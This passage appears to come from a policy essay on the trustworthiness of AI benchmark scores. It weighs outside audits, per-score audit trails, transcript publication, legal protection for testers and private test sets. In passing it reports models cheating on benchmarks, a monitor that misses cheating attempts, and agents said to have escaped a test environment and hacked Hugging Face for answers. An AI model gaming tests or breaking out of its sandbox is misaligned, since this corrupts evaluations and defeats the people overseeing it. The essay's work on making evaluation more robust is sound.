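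Despite these ties, METR published unwelcome findings in May and November. The objections about staff and authority are harder to answer. In Anthropic's wider search for incidents, a first automatic scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. Six people can't read that many, so they would have to rely on samples or on AI reviewers, possibly the company's own. Outside reviewers also lack the authority of bank supervisors, whom a bank can't dismiss. A trust with a role in Anthropic's governance could have asked for an outside review of the risk report, but thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that the trust had not done so.

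Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models and their raw reasoning for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), so secrecy does not always prevent companies from sharing such material with a reviewer. METR (2026) prefers periodic reviews of a whole company to checks at each launch. This makes sense for risks from models that a company uses internally before release, but it means somebody else must check the scores in launch announcements.

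### An audit trail with every score

Ganhotra proposes that leaderboards and launch announcements include an audit trail with every score they publish. The trail would report how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed. It would also cover any requirements that the tests assume but the instructions leave out, the steps taken against leakage, and the remaining uncertainty. If part of the benchmark is known to be cleaner, the publisher would give a second score for that part.

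The rule would also apply to internal benchmarks, which may be its most useful feature. A company can say how many tasks a benchmark has, who reviewed them and how many were found faulty, without revealing any questions. For Expert-SWE, that would at least let readers judge whether 4.6 points is a meaningful gain.

The main weakness is that the company would write the trail itself. The developers of Soofi S would have reported that they had used only the training parts of other benchmarks, because they believed it. A company could also choose whichever "cleaner" subset suits its model. This would be harder if the benchmark's maintainers defined the subset in advance, but somebody has to publish the details first. OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro didn't name the broken tasks, so nobody else can use it to calculate a second score. Publishing the unstated requirements could also let future models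 learn them and pass faulty tests that should have stopped them.

### Transcripts and shared findings

Published transcripts would let readers check how a model got its answers. Terminal-Bench now requires them for passing runs, and OWE-Bench released its own. If companies published transcripts when they launched a model, someone like Monk Z could search them within days.

Companies have several reasons to withhold test transcripts. Transcripts contain questions and often correct answers, so publishing them can contaminate the benchmark for the next generation of models. Records of cyber tests may contain working attacks. A model's raw reasoning is also valuable to competitors as training material, which makes it a trade secret much like the information Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment.

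These are good reasons not to publish every transcript, but weaker reasons to withhold them from a reviewer who agrees to keep them confidential. The four companies in METR's pilot already shared raw reasoning on those terms. Companies could also release transcripts for a random sample of tasks and then retire those tasks. An outsider would have to draw the sample, since a company that chose the tasks could leave out the embarrassing ones.

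CAISI, which found cheating in its own transcripts, encourages evaluators to use AI tools to analyse transcripts, look for cheating, and share what they find so that others can improve their benchmarks (NIST, 2025). Evaluators can do this without releasing any transcripts. But the advice is voluntary, and a company that finds cheating behind its own best score has a reason not to disclose it. CAISI also says the tools need more work to be reliable, and AISI's monitor may still miss attempts at cheating even after several rounds of refinement.

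### Protection for people who report flaws

Outsiders who test a closed model risk losing access or even being sued, because trying to make the model cheat or reveal what it has memorised may break the company's terms of use. In 2025 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed legal protection for outside testers who act in good faith, and coordinated reporting of the flaws they find. Both ideas come from software security, where many companies promise not to sue people who report weaknesses responsibly.

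Coordination would help because the same flaw often affects several organisations. With a shared reporting system, for example, Cursor could have learned that its copies of SWE-bench still contained the future commit history.

Companies may worry that attackers will pose as researchers, so protection would need conditions, such as reporting promptly and not damaging other people's systems. A company might also receive more reports than it can check, especially now that AI systems can write them. Coordinated reporting usually gives the company time to fix a flaw before the public hears of it. This delay is sensible for a security hole that criminals could exploit, but it should be short for a benchmark, because customers would meanwhile go on trusting a score that the company already has reason to doubt.

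Legal protection would mostly help outsiders with the checks they can already make by using a model, because it would not give them transcripts, weights or training data.

### Private test sets

Keeping the questions secret, as with GSM1k, is the most direct protection against memorisation. Secrecy also makes it harder to prepare a model for particular questions, as OpenBlock did for Terminal-Bench with recorded solutions.

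Test questions are hard to keep secret when a model is closed, because they have to pass through the company's servers. The company may promise not to keep them, but outsiders can't verify that. Private answer keys also have to be protected from the models taking the test. According to InternetUA, in July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face in search of answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

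A private test set can still contain faulty tests and unintended cues, and the people most likely to notice them cannot see the questions. Users could report the defective tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 only because they could read them. If the makers write private questions the same way as public ones, both sets will share the same cues, as the two halves of a Kaggle test set do.

Some benchmarks replace their questions instead of hiding them. LiveCodeBench records the date of each coding problem it collects, so evaluators can score a model on problems published after its training data ends. Anyone can inspect the questions, but somebody has to keep finding new ones, and scores from different periods are hard to compare. The owner of a private benchmark could get some of the same benefit by letting an outside auditor inspect the questions before use and publishing them once they are retired.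 Outsiders would still find some flaws late, but they could start looking on a fixed date.
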